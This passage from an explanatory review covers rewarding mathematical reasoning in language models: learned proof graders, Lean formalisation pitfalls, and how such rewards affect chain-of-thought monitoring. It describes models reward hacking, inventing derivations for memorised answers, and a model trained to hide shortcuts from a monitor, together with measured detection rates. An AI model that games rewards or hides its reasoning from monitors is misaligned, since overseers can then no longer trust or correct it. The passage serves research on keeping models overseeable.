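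Using a search that refined many candidate proofs, the model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate contest. Mathematicians graded the proofs. These results are strong evidence that training with a learned grader can produce proofs that experts accept, although the Putnam problems were public for almost a year before the paper appeared.

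The verifier also has to improve as the proofs get harder to grade. In the last two rounds of training, the researchers replaced human grading with repeated checks by the models. A proof received a grade of 1 unless a check found a fault and the checking model confirmed it. In spot checks, these grades agreed well with experts' judgments. But if every check misses the same error, the next round uses the flawed proof as an example of a perfect one.

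### Machine-checked proofs

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics, and its core program, the kernel, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. Writing style has no effect on the result, and a correct guess earns no reward without a proof. The kernel does accept a proof by exhaustive search, which is valid because it covers every case.

The kernel checks the proof against a formal statement, and someone has to translate the problem into that statement. If the translator of the perfect-power problem forgets the condition that n is greater than 1, the correct answer becomes 8, and Lean will accept a valid proof of it. Lean's conventions can cause subtler mistakes, such as when subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so that 3 − 5 equals 0. If the translated conditions contradict each other, any conclusion follows from them.

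Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five Lean benchmarks that reported 4,833 issues, including statements that were trivially true and others that were impossible to prove. The auditors confirmed 398 of these by machine. If training data contains similar mistakes, the model is rewarded for proving trivially true statements, which takes almost no work.

Lean can also help when there is no reference answer. JURY-RL, which Gupta and Joshi include in their survey, takes the most common answer among the rollouts and tries to prove it in Lean before using it for the reward. For one model, this produced an average score of 35.40 on nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56 after training with reference answers. The translation into Lean was the weak point, since only 84.5% of the answers the system accepted were right. The proof also supports only the answer, so a rollout that guesses it would match as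 well as one that derives it.

### Effects on oversight

Developers also read chains of thought to find out what a model is doing, and training on those chains could make them less informative. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) is the main statement of this concern. When a model cheats on a task, its reasoning often shows this openly, for example with the phrase "Let's hack". Korbak, Balesni and colleagues attribute this partly to outcome-only rewards, which put no direct pressure on the reasoning to look good. They warn that rewarding particular features of the reasoning, including valid steps, might make it a less faithful record of how the model reaches its decisions.

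Suppose two rollouts both give 237, the memorised answer to the 2025 AIME problem about divisors. One includes an admission that the answer was recalled, and the other includes an invented derivation that the judge accepts. A reward for sound-looking reasoning favours the second, so training could remove the admission without removing the recall. The same reward would also discourage visible mismatches like the one in the Claude transcript. The experiments described here did not test FAPO, PROF or the Rubric Reward Model for this effect, so it remains a prediction.

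Korbak and colleagues also explain why a model cannot hide all its reasoning on a sufficiently hard problem. The network can perform only a limited number of steps in sequence before it writes the next token, so it has to use the text as working memory. This limit offers less protection against memorised answers, since a model may need very little computation to retrieve one.

Another safeguard is to grade only the finished solution. A proof grader can read the final proof and ignore the thinking before it, and Lean checks only the formal proof. The model then has no direct incentive to tidy up its private reasoning. Some indirect pressure remains, according to Korbak and colleagues, because the same parameters produce both the reasoning and the solution. PROF, FAPO and the Rubric Reward Model instead score the working shown in the response.

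The concern does not rule out rewarding good reasoning. Korbak and colleagues consider it plausible that some forms of process supervision could make models substantially safer, and they suggest that a large improvement might justify a small loss of transparency.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reply that developers can train a model to keep its reasoning informative. Their October 2026 paper adds a training stage that rewards a chain of thought for making the model's own output more predictable:

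reward = [log P(output | its own reasoning) − log average P(output | each chain of thought in the group)] ÷ output length

Suppose a one-token output has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.1 after each of three other chains of thought. The average of the four is 0.275, so the reward is log(0.8/0.275) ≈ 1.07 (natural log). If the model has memorised the answer and gives it a probability of 0.9 with any of the four chains, the reward is 0. The method does not use a judge to assess whether the text looks honest, so the model has no particular judge to deceive. It also limits changes to how the model turns a given chain of thought into an output, which makes it harder for the model to develop a private code.

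The researchers tested the method on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had learned to hide its shortcuts in programming tasks from a monitor. Before the new training, the monitor caught 1.4% of the programs that passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones. Afterwards it caught 37.4%, while its false alarm rate on other programs rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. Rewarding longer reasoning instead raised detection to just 3.9%. The method restored useful information, but the monitor still missed more than 60% of the shortcuts.

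The researchers also applied the method to GPT-OSS-120B after training had shortened the model's reasoning. A judge rated the quality of the text by how complete and readable it was. On graduate-level science questions, the method recovered 56.3% of the lost quality while keeping 80.2% of the reduction in length. On AIME problems, it recovered 23.6% and kept 72.5%.

This objective has a limitation in mathematics, where different derivations should reach the same answer. If every chain of thought in a group correctly derives 7 and the output is only that number, 7 is equally likely after each chain and the reward is 0, as it is when the model recalls the answer. Like the CIR and SR rewards, the objective does not measure whether the reasoning is valid.
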